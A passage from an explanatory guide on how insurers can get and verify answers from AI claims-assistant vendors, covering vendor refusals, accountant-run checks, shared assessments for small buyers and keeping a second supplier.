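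The insurer can report a false answer to the FTC but can't sue under the FTC Act, though some state laws allow similar claims. The agency pursues few cases and is more likely to notice an advertisement than an answer in a confidential questionnaire. The insurer still has its own duties to its policyholders, who can complain about a wrong refusal no matter who caused it.

### Why a vendor may refuse to answer

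A vendor can have good reasons to refuse to answer. A detailed list of the attacks its monitors miss would help an attacker, and a description of how it filters training data might help a competitor. Answering also takes time. If a developer had 100,000 business customers and each sent 30 questions a year that took ten minutes each to answer, the answers would take 500,000 hours a year, which is the work of about 300 full-time employees.

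When a vendor withholds an answer, the buyer should check that the reason fits the question. Trade secrecy is a reason to withhold a training method, but hardly a reason to withhold the job title of the person who signs releases. Where the reason does fit, the vendor can often still answer in a limited way. It can let two of the insurer's staff read a document for an hour under a confidentiality agreement, without taking copies. It can also give a range instead of an exact figure, or describe a weakness after fixing it.

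Another way is to have an accountant answer the questions. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the accountant carries out checks that the parties specify and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. The accountant might check 25 randomly chosen release decisions and report how many lacked a signature, so the insurer learns the number without seeing the files. One report can serve many customers if the vendor and the accountant agree to that from the start, which also addresses the complaint about cost.

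If a vendor refuses to answer a question and rejects every reasonable alternative to it, the insurer should score the vendor 0 on that subject. The insurer has no evidence of good practice, even though the refusal doesn't prove bad practice.

### What small buyers can do

A small insurer with 2,000 claims a year can't negotiate seven special terms or pay for an assessor, but it can share the work with others. Suppose 40 small insurers ask their trade association to send one set of questions and hire one assessor for $60,000. Each insurer would pay $1,500, and the vendor would answer once instead of 40 times. The GovAI Coalition's registry of vendor forms does part of this for US public bodies, but an industry scheme should also spend much of its money on checking the answers. Members should each decide for themselves whether to buy, because jointly refusing could break competition law.

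Published reviews, such as METR's reports on Anthropic, are free to read, though they cover the developer and not the vendor. A small insurer can also choose a narrower use from the start, since that needs no cooperation. The Observer article recommends shorter contracts where possible, which help a buyer that can't negotiate a right to leave.

A second supplier also gives a small buyer protection that doesn't depend on winning a dispute. In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026) recalls that in 2011 a major database supplier stopped developing software for a type of server that ran many companies' most critical systems. She writes that those companies had contracts but lacked options. Her article is an opinion piece by a technology consultant, but the argument applies well to AI. Anthropic's terms, for example, allow it to suspend a customer, without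 liability for the consequences, if circumstances described in the terms would make serving that customer materially more expensive.

The second supplier can't rely on the same model and cloud platform as the first, because two claims assistants that share both will probably fail together. The buyer also needs its claims records in a format that the second product can read, and it should run a small batch of claims through that product twice a year. If even this costs too much, the buyer can fall back on the old manual process, as long as enough people still remember how to do it.
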